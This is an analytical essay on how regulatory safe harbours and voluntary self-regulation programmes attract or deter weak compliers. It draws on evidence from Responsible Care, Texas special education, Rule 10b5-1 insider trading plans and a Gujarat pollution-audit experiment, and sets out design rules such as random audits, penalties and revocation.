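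A yearly review should catch much of what TRUSTe's reliance on self-assessment missed. But the programme may carry out the review itself, and the section does not prohibit it from depending on fees from the operators it reviews.

The FTC now receives more information about how programmes operate. Since October 2025 they have had to send it an annual report that names their members, lists those that have left, and includes copies of consumer complaints about violations. Programmes must also describe each disciplinary action and disclose whether they sell members other services, such as training. The report gives the results of the yearly reviews only in aggregate, but the FTC can ask for individual results, which programmes must keep for three years. The FTC can revoke a programme's approval if the programme's guidelines or its enforcement of them fall short.

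Programmes must also publish a list of the sites they certify and update it every six months. A researcher could use these lists to repeat Edelman's test on children's sites and correct its main weakness. If she tested a broad sample of sites now, she would have pre-certification results for some of the sites that join later.

### Responsible Care

Environmental researchers have had records like this for decades, because larger American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, partly because a 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

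The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt codes containing over 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for failing to comply.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted what each facility would emit, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A firm was relatively dirty if its facilities emitted more than predicted.

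In 1990, dirtier firms were more likely to be members. About 8.6% of firms belonged. By a rough calculation from the study's coefficients, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's relative emissions would raise its chance of belonging from 8.6% to 12%. An increase of one standard deviation in the dirtiness of its branch of the industry would raise that chance more, to about 20%. Large firms and firms with well-known names were also more likely to belong.

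The 1990 figures are an imperfect test of which firms want such a programme, because a firm that was already in the association for its lobbying got Responsible Care as part of its membership. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew that the codes came with membership. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, although the link was only about half as strong. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms left to protect their reputations, and the firms that did leave were, if anything, dirty ones.

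The association's members also improved more slowly than other firms once the programme began. Before 1990, both groups had been cutting emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. That timing makes the gap look like moral hazard.

King and Lenox also compared each firm's progress since 1990 with that of other firms in its sector. Responsible Care members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for permanent differences between firms. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

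Some of this may have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. A firm that needs few workers for its output would also look dirty, because emissions are predicted from employee numbers. The programme may also have led non-members to improve by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to them.

The codes also cover more than emissions. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews with managers at 16 mid-sized members. Some managers said Responsible Care had changed little, but all 16 firms had introduced audits of how their carriers handled chemicals. An improvement of that kind would not appear in a factory's emissions report.

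The average may combine two groups of members that joined for different reasons. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) suggests that big chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont joined because they suffer most when the industry's reputation falls, while dirtier firms joined for protection. A member being sued could cite the codes as evidence that it had not been negligent. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which uses ten years of chemical industry data, gives more weight to the first motive. It suggests that firms take part to keep a useful institution going, even though outsiders share the benefit. If the large firms had quit, membership would probably have been worth much less to the dirtier ones.

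### Expulsion and outside checks

Lenox also describes a study in which he and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, using data on over 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling non-compliant members, which the less successful ones lacked. Lenox offers this as a speculative explanation for the difference, and his account gives no effect sizes.

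Nash describes how the four programmes worked in about 2000.

| Programme | Who had to adopt it | Outside check | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | All members | Optional, by a team that included industry managers | Disclosure to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | All members | Compulsory every three years | Expulsion |
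| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | All members | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | Volunteers, about a third of members | None | Informal at most |

The distributors have the clearest record of expulsions. In 1995 their association expelled three companies for refusing an outside review of their environmental policies, which they could have done by post. It later introduced on-site audits and expelled nine more companies for refusing them. None of the 12 had failed an audit. If they refused because they expected to fail, the requirement screened out weak compliers, as a good entry test should. But some may only have disliked the cost, and outsiders can't check the companies' records because the association won't name them.

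Responsible Care also put pressure on its laggards. From 1996 the association disclosed their names to a committee of its board, whose members and staff then urged these firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned, though the association had expelled none.

A comparison of four programmes can't separate the effect of expulsion from the effect of pressure from suppliers and customers. The distributors' suppliers were large chemical companies that wanted proof of safe handling, so a distributor that lost its membership could also lose business. The textile programme was meant to please customers such as The Gap and Levi's. A sanction probably works better when a firm's suppliers or customers care about it.

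An outside audit can also check the wrong thing. The distributors' standard audit would confirm that a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals. Some chemical manufacturers wanted to know how its workers actually unloaded the trucks, so they negotiated a more demanding inspection. A group of 18 manufacturers, customers who rely on the result, pays for it instead of the company under inspection.

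American antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to punish one another, which King and Lenox give as one reason for Responsible Care's leniency. The distributors' expulsions suggest that antitrust law is not a complete excuse. Robert Pitofsky of the FTC similarly argued in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that rigid or outdated readings of antitrust law should not block well-intentioned self-regulation, but he also warned that firms can use self-regulation to damage their rivals.

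Responsible Care has since become stricter. According to a defence of the programme reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new system had replaced its management codes, and it had added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King believes that his research with Lenox helped, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites a federal report that gives it a direct role in the reforms.

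The American Chemistry Council, as the manufacturers' association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members. In the period King and Lenox studied, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and members did no better than non-members, so a fall among members is weak evidence of what the programme achieved. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with non-members to find out whether the audits have changed who joins or how members behave.

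### When the cleaner plants join

Some environmental authorities reward members of voluntary programmes with lighter regulation. One American programme has offered less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits, according to Innes and Sam (2008).

Mexico's Clean Industry Program seems to have attracted plants that could safely be given such relief. Foster and Gutierrez (2016) find that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to seek its certificate, though they can't observe those costs directly, so the finding depends on their model's assumptions. They also use remote-sensing estimates of air quality, which suggest that certification had little effect on the certified plants' own emissions, as one would expect if plants that could comply cheaply were mostly doing so already.

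Pollution still fell overall. The authorities seem to have treated the certificate as a sign of good compliance, inspected more often, and targeted their inspections better. The programme's main benefit therefore came from plants that had not joined it.

A simple comparison of members and non-members could easily miss a programme's effect on uncertified plants. Suppose certified plants emit 50 units each before and after a programme begins, while uncertified plants go from 100 to 70 because inspectors visit them more often. The certified plants are cleaner throughout but do not improve. An evaluator who looked only at rates of improvement might conclude that certification had made them complacent, when the programme had cut pollution by helping inspectors focus on uncertified plants.

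Chemical firms that stayed out of Responsible Care improved faster than members, and extra attention to non-members may also explain part of the difference. But in this programme the members were the dirtier firms, so anyone who took membership as a sign of good conduct would have pressured the cleaner ones.

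## Do firms lower their standards to the line a safe harbour draws?

A safe harbour can change how firms behave even if it doesn't affect which firms join. Morse argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that conduct converges on the line, and this applies to firms as well as to lobbyists buying $10 meals. Some firms raise their standards to reach the line, and others lower theirs to it.

Suppose the law requires financial advisers to make reasonable inquiries for each client, and a new safe harbour protects any adviser who spends at least four hours on these inquiries. Each hour costs an adviser 100.

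| Adviser | Hours before | Work plus expected sanctions | Cost of four protected hours | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 700 + 0 | 400 | 4 |
| Hurried | 2 | 200 + 300 | 400 | 4 |
| Careless | 1 | 100 + 250 | 400 | 1 |

The cautious adviser used to work seven hours because she feared sanctions if she did less. She now works only the four hours that the safe harbour requires. The hurried adviser works two more hours to reach four, because the extra work is less of a burden to him than the sanctions he avoids. The careless adviser carries on as before, because his clients rarely complain and he expects to lose less that way than by working four hours.

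The three advisers now spend nine hours in total instead of ten. Their clients may still be better off if the third and fourth hours of an inquiry usually turn up more than the fifth, sixth and seventh. The example also assumes that only fear kept the cautious adviser working. If she spent seven hours because she cared about her clients or her reputation, the safe harbour gives her no reason to work less.

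### When someone else decides

Morse expects this convergence to be stronger when an intermediary, such as a compliance department, applies the safe harbour for others. One reason is cost. More than a million American employers a year use E-Verify, a federal database of people who may legally work in the country, and an employer who checks it faces no penalty if a new employee later turns out to be ineligible. As the University of Texas School of Law explains, an applicant whose name is misspelled in the database could show a green card instead, but the employer would then have to train staff to check other documents and may find it cheaper to turn her away.

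Compliance departments exist to keep their companies out of trouble, so they value eliminating the risk of a penalty more than most people would. A compliance officer who forbids a lawful deal is unlikely to be blamed for the lost profit.

Intermediaries can also choose who bears the burden of reaching the line. In the 1990s the US Department of Education said it would treat a college's sports programme as non-discriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those in the student body. Suppose half of a college's students are women, but it has 300 male athletes and 200 female ones. It can add 100 places for women or cut 100 places for men, and either change gives it the same protection. Colleges expanded women's rowing and cut men's teams with fewer powerful supporters, such as wrestling and gymnastics, but Morse told her law school that none cut its football team.

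The sports rule increased opportunities for women, as intended. It harmed male wrestlers because it let colleges meet a ratio by cutting the number of male athletes.

### Special education in Texas

In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag them for audit over their special education numbers if no more than 8.5% of their pupils received these services. The statewide share was then 11.7%. Over the next decade it fell to 8.6%, according to the University of Texas School of Law.

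State data reported by the Associated Press (2018) show that about 32,000 fewer pupils received special education in 2016–17 than in 2003–04, although total enrolment had grown by around a million to more than 5.3 million. At a rate of 11.7%, about 620,000 of those 5.3 million pupils would have received it. At the actual rate of 8.6%, about 456,000 did, some 164,000 fewer. The Houston Chronicle, whose 2016 investigation exposed the policy, put the number of children denied services at around 150,000 (reported in WFDD's *Department of Education Finds Texas Violated Special Education Law*).

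The difference measures denials only if the original 11.7% was roughly the right share. According to Wrightslaw, a website on special education law, the state defended the policy by saying that districts had been placing children in special education unnecessarily. Some districts may have done so, but the national average was 13%, so Texas as a whole was not obviously placing too many. The individual refusals are also hard to reconcile with that defence. Education Week (2018) describes a young child with Down syndrome whose school initially refused him services because he could read at grade level.

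Federal investigators visited the agency and 12 districts in February 2017, Courthouse News reports. In January 2018 the US Department of Education found that Texas had broken the federal law on educating children with disabilities. *Texas Illegally Suppressed Special Education Enrollment, Ed. Dept. Finds* (Samuels, 2018) reports that the department ordered the state to find and test pupils whom schools should have referred for evaluation. State officials said that 8.5% had never been a cap. The department accepted that Texas had not expressly told districts to limit numbers, but found that the figure had that effect. Morse's argument predicts this, since a district administrator who wants to avoid an audit has reason to stay under the figure without being ordered to.

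Texas dropped the 8.5% line in 2017, and special education enrolment then surged. This supports the view that the line had held numbers down, although the publicity and the federal investigation would also have pushed districts to admit more children.

Adverse selection can't explain the fall in Texas, because protection was automatic and most districts presumably started above 8.5%, given the statewide average. They got inside the line by changing what they did. But the figures show convergence only from above. A district that already had 6% of its pupils in special education was safe from this kind of scrutiny and had no new reason to identify more.

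The line also didn't measure compliance, because federal law entitles every eligible child to services and a percentage can't show whether a district has turned any away. Only districts with few disabled children could reach the line without breaking the law. Morse argues that if parents had sued, a court should have struck the policy down, because the state intended the result and controlled the districts that produced it.

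### Ticking boxes in Australian financial advice

Section 961B of Australia's Corporations Act requires financial advisers to act in their clients' best interests. Its second subsection is a safe harbour that lists steps advisers can take to show they have done so. Kenneth Hayne, who led a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) into the financial industry, criticised this arrangement in his 2019 final report.

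Hayne complained that the list had replaced the judgement it was supposed to demonstrate. He wrote that, in practice, the safe harbour required "little or no independent inquiry into, or assessment of, products" by an adviser. Brownlee (2019), in *RC proposal for best interests duty pegged as win for advisers*, reports that Hayne thought a "tick a box" approach could undermine the broader duty. An adviser could record a client's goals, complete the other steps, and still recommend her employer's fund without asking whether a rival's was cheaper.

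Hayne did not think altering the list was likely to work. He wrote that removing it would be "not without merit", but recommended that the government first let other changes to the industry take effect and then review whether the list was still needed.

Grant Holley, a lawyer whose firm advises the industry, thought that removing the safe harbour might help advisers. To rely on it, they have to show that they followed its steps. Without it, Holley said, anyone who accused an adviser of breaking the duty would have to prove the accusation. But the safe harbour is optional, so an adviser who finds the steps burdensome can already ignore them and defend her advice on its merits. Holley's view makes more sense if advisers and their employers treat the steps as compulsory, as Morse would expect.

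Every adviser owes the duty and can use the list, so Hayne's criticism is about advisers' conduct, not about which advisers the safe harbour attracts. It doesn't show how much advisers inquired before the list existed. Some may have been like the hurried adviser in the example, and done more because of the list. To find out, a researcher would need client files from before and after the list took effect, and would have to judge the advice itself, since the safe harbour rewards well-completed files.

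### Trading plans for company insiders

American securities law offers much better data. Executives and directors often hold a lot of their own company's shares and want to sell some, but the law bars them from trading on important information that the public lacks. Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, gives them a defence if they arrange their trades in advance. An executive might instruct a broker in January to sell 1,000 shares a month from March. If she learns in April that profits have collapsed, the later sales can still go ahead, provided she made the plan in good faith and had no such information in January.

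An investigator can easily check when an executive adopted a trading plan, but not what she knew that day. The defence was also never a safe harbour in the strict sense. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, call it reasonably strong but not definitive, and cite two cases in which courts found it unpersuasive because executives had sold soon after adopting a plan or had made unusually large sales.

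#### Who adopted plans, and what they did with them

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under plans tended to follow good company performance and precede bad performance. Insiders with plans also timed their sales better than colleagues without them. An earlier draft put numbers on this, according to Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny*. Over six months, trades under plans beat the market by more than 6%, compared with 1.9% for other executives at the same companies. (A seller beats the market when the shares do worse than the market after she sells.)

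Two of Jagolinzer's other findings help separate insiders' reasons for adopting plans from their conduct afterwards. In a random sample of newly adopted plans, he found that a substantial proportion were adopted shortly before the company disclosed bad news. This suggests adverse selection, with some insiders adopting plans because they already had something to hide. He also found that insiders tended to cancel plans early when the company's performance was about to improve, so that they didn't sell too cheaply. This happened after they had adopted the plans, and the rule made it easy. The SEC had reasoned that there could be no securities fraud without a trade, and cancelling a planned sale involves no trade.

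Innocent plans can produce some of the same patterns. Sen, who estimates that plans accounted for about 45% of top managers' sales in 2006, points to limit orders, which sell shares only at or above a set price. If a plan sells more shares as the price rises, its sales will cluster near the peak even though the seller didn't foresee it. But limit orders don't explain why insiders adopted plans before bad news or cancelled them before good news.

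Later researchers also disagree about whether plan users are worse than other insiders. According to Kim and colleagues, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them. An average for all plans may hide a minority of suspicious ones. In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Quinn and Tayan looked for ways to identify those.

Larcker and colleagues had data on 20,595 plans that executives used to sell restricted stock between 2016 and 2020. The records were hard to get because executives filed 99% of the relevant forms by post and the SEC destroyed the paper copies after 90 days. The researchers measured how each share performed against its industry in the six months after the first planned sale.

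| Wait between adopting the plan and first sale | Share of plans | Later return compared with industry |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | about 14% | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | about 25% | −1.5% |
| Over 60 days | about 61% | No sign of avoided losses |

A short wait was one of their three warning signs. Another was a plan with only one sale, which makes little sense for somebody who wants to reduce a large holding gradually. Nearly half of the plans had only one sale, and those that also had short waits came before falls of 4% on average. The third was a plan that an executive adopted and began using before the company announced that quarter's earnings, when she probably had a good idea of what they would be. Plans without any of these signs did not systematically avoid losses.

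The gain for a typical executive was modest. The median sale within 30 days was $573,000, and a 2.5% fall on that is about $14,000. But in a 2022 analysis that Kim and colleagues cite, the Wall Street Journal calculated that insiders who sold within 60 days made $500 million more in total than they would have made by waiting three months.

#### After the SEC moved the line

In December 2022 the SEC changed the conditions. According to Miller Nash's *SEC Rule Amendments on Insider Trading Arrangements*, officers and directors must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it, and longer if the company has not yet filed its results for that quarter. They must also certify that they have no inside information, and can use only one single-sale plan a year. The amendments bar most overlapping plans, which had let insiders cancel whichever one turned out badly.

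Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Before the new rule, 31.1% of plan sales with a known adoption date took place within 90 days of adoption. Afterwards only 1.7% did, and some of those came from older plans that the rule did not cover. Most of the sales that would once have come within 90 days instead took place between 90 and 120 days after adoption.

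So insiders moved to the line, and in this case that raised their standards, because nearly a third of earlier sales had fallen short of the line the SEC set. The Texas line, by contrast, was below the average district's existing practice. The amended rule also gave insiders who had been waiting longer than 90 days little reason to wait less, because the old rule had already allowed them to sell the next day.

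The 31.1% figure depends on insiders disclosing when they adopted their plans, and only about half of plan sales before the change included that date. If insiders who sold quickly were more likely to omit the date, the true share was higher and the improvement larger. About a fifth of plan sales after the change still lacked a date, so a few quick sales may be uncounted there too.

The longer wait seems to have stopped insiders from using what they know. After the change, shares did better following plan sales than they had under the old rules, by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and 6.3 points over 180 days. Insiders also became less likely to sell under a plan just before the company missed its earnings forecast. Part of the change in returns could reflect the market, which fell for much of 2022 and rose later. But returns after sales outside plans, in the same market, improved by only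 0.8 points over 30 days and not measurably over 180.

Plan sales could have improved because the worst users left or because those who stayed behaved better. Kim and colleagues looked at insiders who, before the change, had at least once sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. They call these insiders potential abusers, but the label is broad, since the group made 69.3% of transactions by their measure. The group's use of plans fell by 8.6 percentage points more than other insiders' did, so some of the weaker compliers probably left. Those who kept using plans also avoided fewer losses than before, so the departures can't fully explain the improvement.

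After the conditions became stricter, the share of all sales made under plans fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.3%, though critics had warned that insiders would move their trades outside plans. Patchy reporting before the change may hide a somewhat larger fall. Potential abusers made far fewer sales under plans and about as many as before outside them, so they seem to have given up many of their quick sales instead of moving them. But their sales outside plans still showed signs of opportunism.

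Cancellation also remains a weak point. Companies must now disclose in their next quarterly or annual report that an insider has ended a plan, and Kim and colleagues find that share prices tend to rise after these cancellations. The 90-day wait limits how soon an executive can sell but has much less effect on whether she goes through with the sale. She can wait the full 90 days and still cancel when she expects good news.

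The rule may also have harmed other investors. At companies where quick sales had been common, share prices became slightly less efficient after the change, by a measure that compares how much prices vary over short and longer intervals. Insiders' sales had given the market some information, even if the insiders should not have been profiting from it.

#### The part that compliance departments played

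Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, accept that insiders changed their behaviour but question how much of the change the rule caused directly. Companies have their own insider trading policies, which often go further than the law. Many ban all trading at certain times of the quarter, whether or not an executive has inside information. From 2020, regulators and law firms were urging companies to tighten these policies. In November 2022 the law firm Morrison & Foerster advised its clients to adopt waiting periods, which the SEC did not yet require.

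The improvement was concentrated at companies where quick sales had been common. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the rule had the most effect where internal controls were weak. Honigsberg and Jackson reply that these companies also had the most room to improve their own controls, and that the rule may have worked partly by prompting them to do so.

The timing helps to separate the two explanations for the 90-day wait. Sales within 90 days stayed at around 30% of plan sales until the rule took effect, then dropped almost to zero. If companies had been acting mainly on their lawyers' advice, the share should have started falling earlier. The improvement in returns is harder to attribute, since a company that introduced the wait could have started checking its executives' plans more carefully at the same time.

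Company policies can also make an optional defence compulsory or rule it out. Kim and colleagues count 49 companies, including Amazon and JP Morgan, where insiders always sell through plans, and 939 where they never do. At those companies, whether an executive uses a plan is weak evidence of whether she has anything to hide, because the choice may not have been hers.

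## Which design rules keep weak compliers out?

The SEC changed several conditions at once when it tightened the trading-plan defence in 2022, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Other authorities can choose from a similar set of rules. In roughly the order a firm meets them, these are eligibility limits, advance notice, a minimum period of membership, disclosure on entry, a substantive test, random audits, penalties for false entry, revocation and expiry.

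A firm joins a safe harbour if R + S(q) − Q(q) is above zero, where q is how well the firm complies, R is the cost of ordinary review, S is the sanctions the firm expects under that review, and Q is the cost of joining. Most of these rules raise Q. To attract strong compliers more than weak ones, they have to make joining cost more for weak firms than for strong firms, and the difference has to exceed the extra sanctions that weak firms avoid by joining.

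### Who may join, and for how long

An eligibility limit stops some firms from choosing the safe harbour, which has the same effect as setting Q impossibly high for them. The OECD's 2013 guidance on transfer pricing includes three sample agreements that pairs of countries can adapt for low-risk manufacturing, distribution and research. Each one excludes firms above a certain size, firms in listed industries, and any firm whose prices led to a large adjustment in a recent audit. The OECD left the figures for the countries to fill in. Only the audit rule depends on past compliance, and it misses firms that have reported too little profit for years but were never audited.

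Limits on size and complexity keep out the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The OECD's *Safe Harbours and Penalty Relief* describes a short-term safe harbour from the global minimum tax that works this way. A group qualifies in a country if its revenue and income there are small, if its tax rate is high enough, or if it earns no more than a routine profit. The test relies on the group's accounts and the country-by-country report it already files, so an honest group can show with little extra work that it qualifies.

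Firms can get round limits like these by rearranging their transactions. The OECD warned in 2013 that taxpayers may break a transaction into parts so that each looks small or simple. It also warned of "safe harbour shopping", in which a group routes its dealings through whichever country has the most generous terms. A limit can also be unfair, since two competitors of nearly the same size may fall on opposite sides of it.

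Advance notice limits what the firm knows when it decides, without changing Q. Suppose a subsidiary has sales of 1,000 and earns a margin of 8% in good years and 2% in bad ones, and the safe harbour margin is 5%. If it can choose after the year ends, it will use the safe harbour in good years and report a profit of 50, and use the ordinary rules in bad years and report 20. It will report an average of 35 a year, although it earns an average of 50. If it has to choose before the year begins, and can't predict which kind of year it will be, it will report an average of 50 under either option.

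To deal with firms that opt in and out, the OECD suggests making them give advance notice and commit to the safe harbour for several years. The commitment helps when a firm can see only one year ahead, like the Italian electrician with a full order book. Over two good years and two bad ones, the subsidiary above would report a total of 200 under either method.

The sample agreements are weaker than this advice. They let a firm elect for the current year instead of committing for several years. The notice must include audited accounts for the year it covers, so the firm can't give notice until that year is over. A contract signed before the year began provides a partial safeguard. It must pay the subsidiary at the agreed level, and the group would have to depart from it to report less in a bad year.

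Neither remedy keeps out a firm that complies poorly every year. At a flat price of 10, the weak firm in the three-firm example gains 50 a year, or 250 over a five-year commitment. The strong firm gains only 10 a year, and is more likely to be deterred because its business might change during that time.

### What an applicant has to show

Disclosure on entry gives the authority something to check. Under the OECD's sample agreements, a firm has to describe its transactions, identify the related companies involved, show how it calculated its income, and promise to answer the tax authority's questions within 60 days. Every applicant has to do this work, but a weak complier has more to lose if the authority might act on what it reads. Disclosure can also benefit honest firms. OECD guidance reproduced in *Baseline marketing and distribution activities* suggests that distributors who supply the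 relevant information may face fewer follow-up requests and audits.

If nobody reads the file, though, disclosure costs the weak firm little more than it costs anyone else.

A substantive test examines compliance itself. In the earlier example, only the strong firm found the test worth taking, but every firm there faced an equally strict examiner. In practice, firms can often choose their certifier and may pick the most lenient one, a practice called certifier shopping. If a second certifier will pass any firm for 15, the weak firm goes from losing 10 by joining to gaining 45, while the strong firm still gains 5.

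Certifier shopping can happen without bribery, since noticing that strict competitors lose customers is enough to make a certifier lenient. A certifier that decides the result in advance can also charge less than strict competitors, because it doesn't have to pay for measurement.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to stop this comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

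Since 1996, Gujarat had required a yearly audit of plants with a high potential to pollute, in which an outside firm measured their pollution on three visits. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At the price plants reported, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

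The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
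- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
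| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, the particulate readings that auditors reported were bunched just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but actual particulate levels were not. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while back-checks found 59% above it.

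The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little. Several very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

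The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate tests change a firm's behaviour only to the extent that the regulator acts on the results.

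Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

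Not every customer wants a lenient auditor. The researchers mention some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. Random assignment also has a drawback where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. In such cases they suggest longer assignments.

The experiment shows how to make a test more honest, but not which plants would volunteer for it, because these audits were compulsory. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the penalty could be closure, and the reform didn't noticeably change that share. Some had a legitimate reason, such as a change of product, but the results suggest that especially dirty plants were among them, which hints that such plants might also stay out of an optional scheme. That would be useful if the authority then inspected them.

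Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work must be double-checked. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set the fee in advance.

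India's national rules don't go as far. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment, bars auditors with family or financial ties to a project, and can ban those who falsify data. But it leaves fees to later guidelines, and its list of auditors' tasks includes audits assigned by the project's own developer, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The ministry still carries out its own inspections, and an official's report overrides an auditor's if the two conflict, so a good audit in India is not a safe harbour.

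### Random audits and penalties for false entry

A regulator can also audit a sample of members itself after they join. In the three-firm example with a flat price of 10, every firm joined and the weak firm gained the most. Suppose the regulator now audits a random quarter of members and charges any violator six times the ordinary sanction. On average, a member would then pay one and a half times the sanctions it would have faced under review.

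| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying out | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Flat price of joining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected penalty as a member | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Total cost of joining | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| Gain from joining | 10 | 5 | −10 |

Only the weak firm stays out. If P is the flat price, a the share of members audited and m the multiple of the ordinary sanction, then

G = R − P + (1 − a × m) × S

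When the audit rate times the penalty multiple (a × m) is above 1, firms that expect more sanctions gain less from joining, so selection is advantageous. When it is below 1, those firms gain more. An authority that audits one member in 20 therefore needs a multiple above 20. The IRS reviewed so few of its tip agreements that no realistic fine could have made up for the lack of review.

This result no longer holds if violations are hard to detect. If an audit finds only half of what a full review would, the expected penalties halve and joining costs the three firms 10, 17.5 and 40. All three join, and the weak firm gains the most. If ordinary review also finds only half as much as before, the weak firm's cost of staying out falls to 40, the same as its cost of joining. If violations are any harder to find than that, it joins.

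It also fails if a firm cannot pay the penalty. Suppose review would certainly cost the weak firm 40, so that the penalty for a member is 240, but the firm has only 100 to lose. Its expected penalty is 25 instead of 60. Joining costs it 35 in total, and it gains 25, more than either of the others. A higher multiple makes no difference, because the firm would go bankrupt either way.

The usual remedy is a deposit or guarantee. Gujarat's regulator had required about 3% of the plants in the experiment to post a bank guarantee against their future environmental performance. If every applicant had to deposit 240, the weak firm could no longer escape the penalty by going bankrupt. But if tying up the money costs 5% a year, the deposit costs each firm 12, which is more than the strong firm gains from joining.

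Some weak firms don't know they are weak, so the threat of a penalty doesn't keep them out. Random audits will find some of them later, but six times the ordinary sanction seems harsh for an honest mistake, and an official may be reluctant to impose it. The authority could keep the high multiple for firms that lied when they joined, but it would then have to prove what each firm knew at the time. Disputes of that kind account for much of the cost of case-by-case review.

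### Revocation and expiry

Revocation alone does little to discourage weak firms from joining, because it only sends them back to ordinary review. A weak firm that gains 50 a year until the authority expels it has lost nothing by joining.

Expulsion deters such firms only if it leaves them worse off than if they had never joined. Collecting the sanctions they avoided isn't quite enough. If the authority expels the weak firm after three years and collects the 120 in sanctions it avoided, the firm has still saved 10 a year, because joining cost less than review. It must also face a further penalty, such as a fine or, as with the American chemical distributors, lost business. An authority must also be willing to revoke a firm's safe harbour, which the IRS rarely was with its tip agreements.

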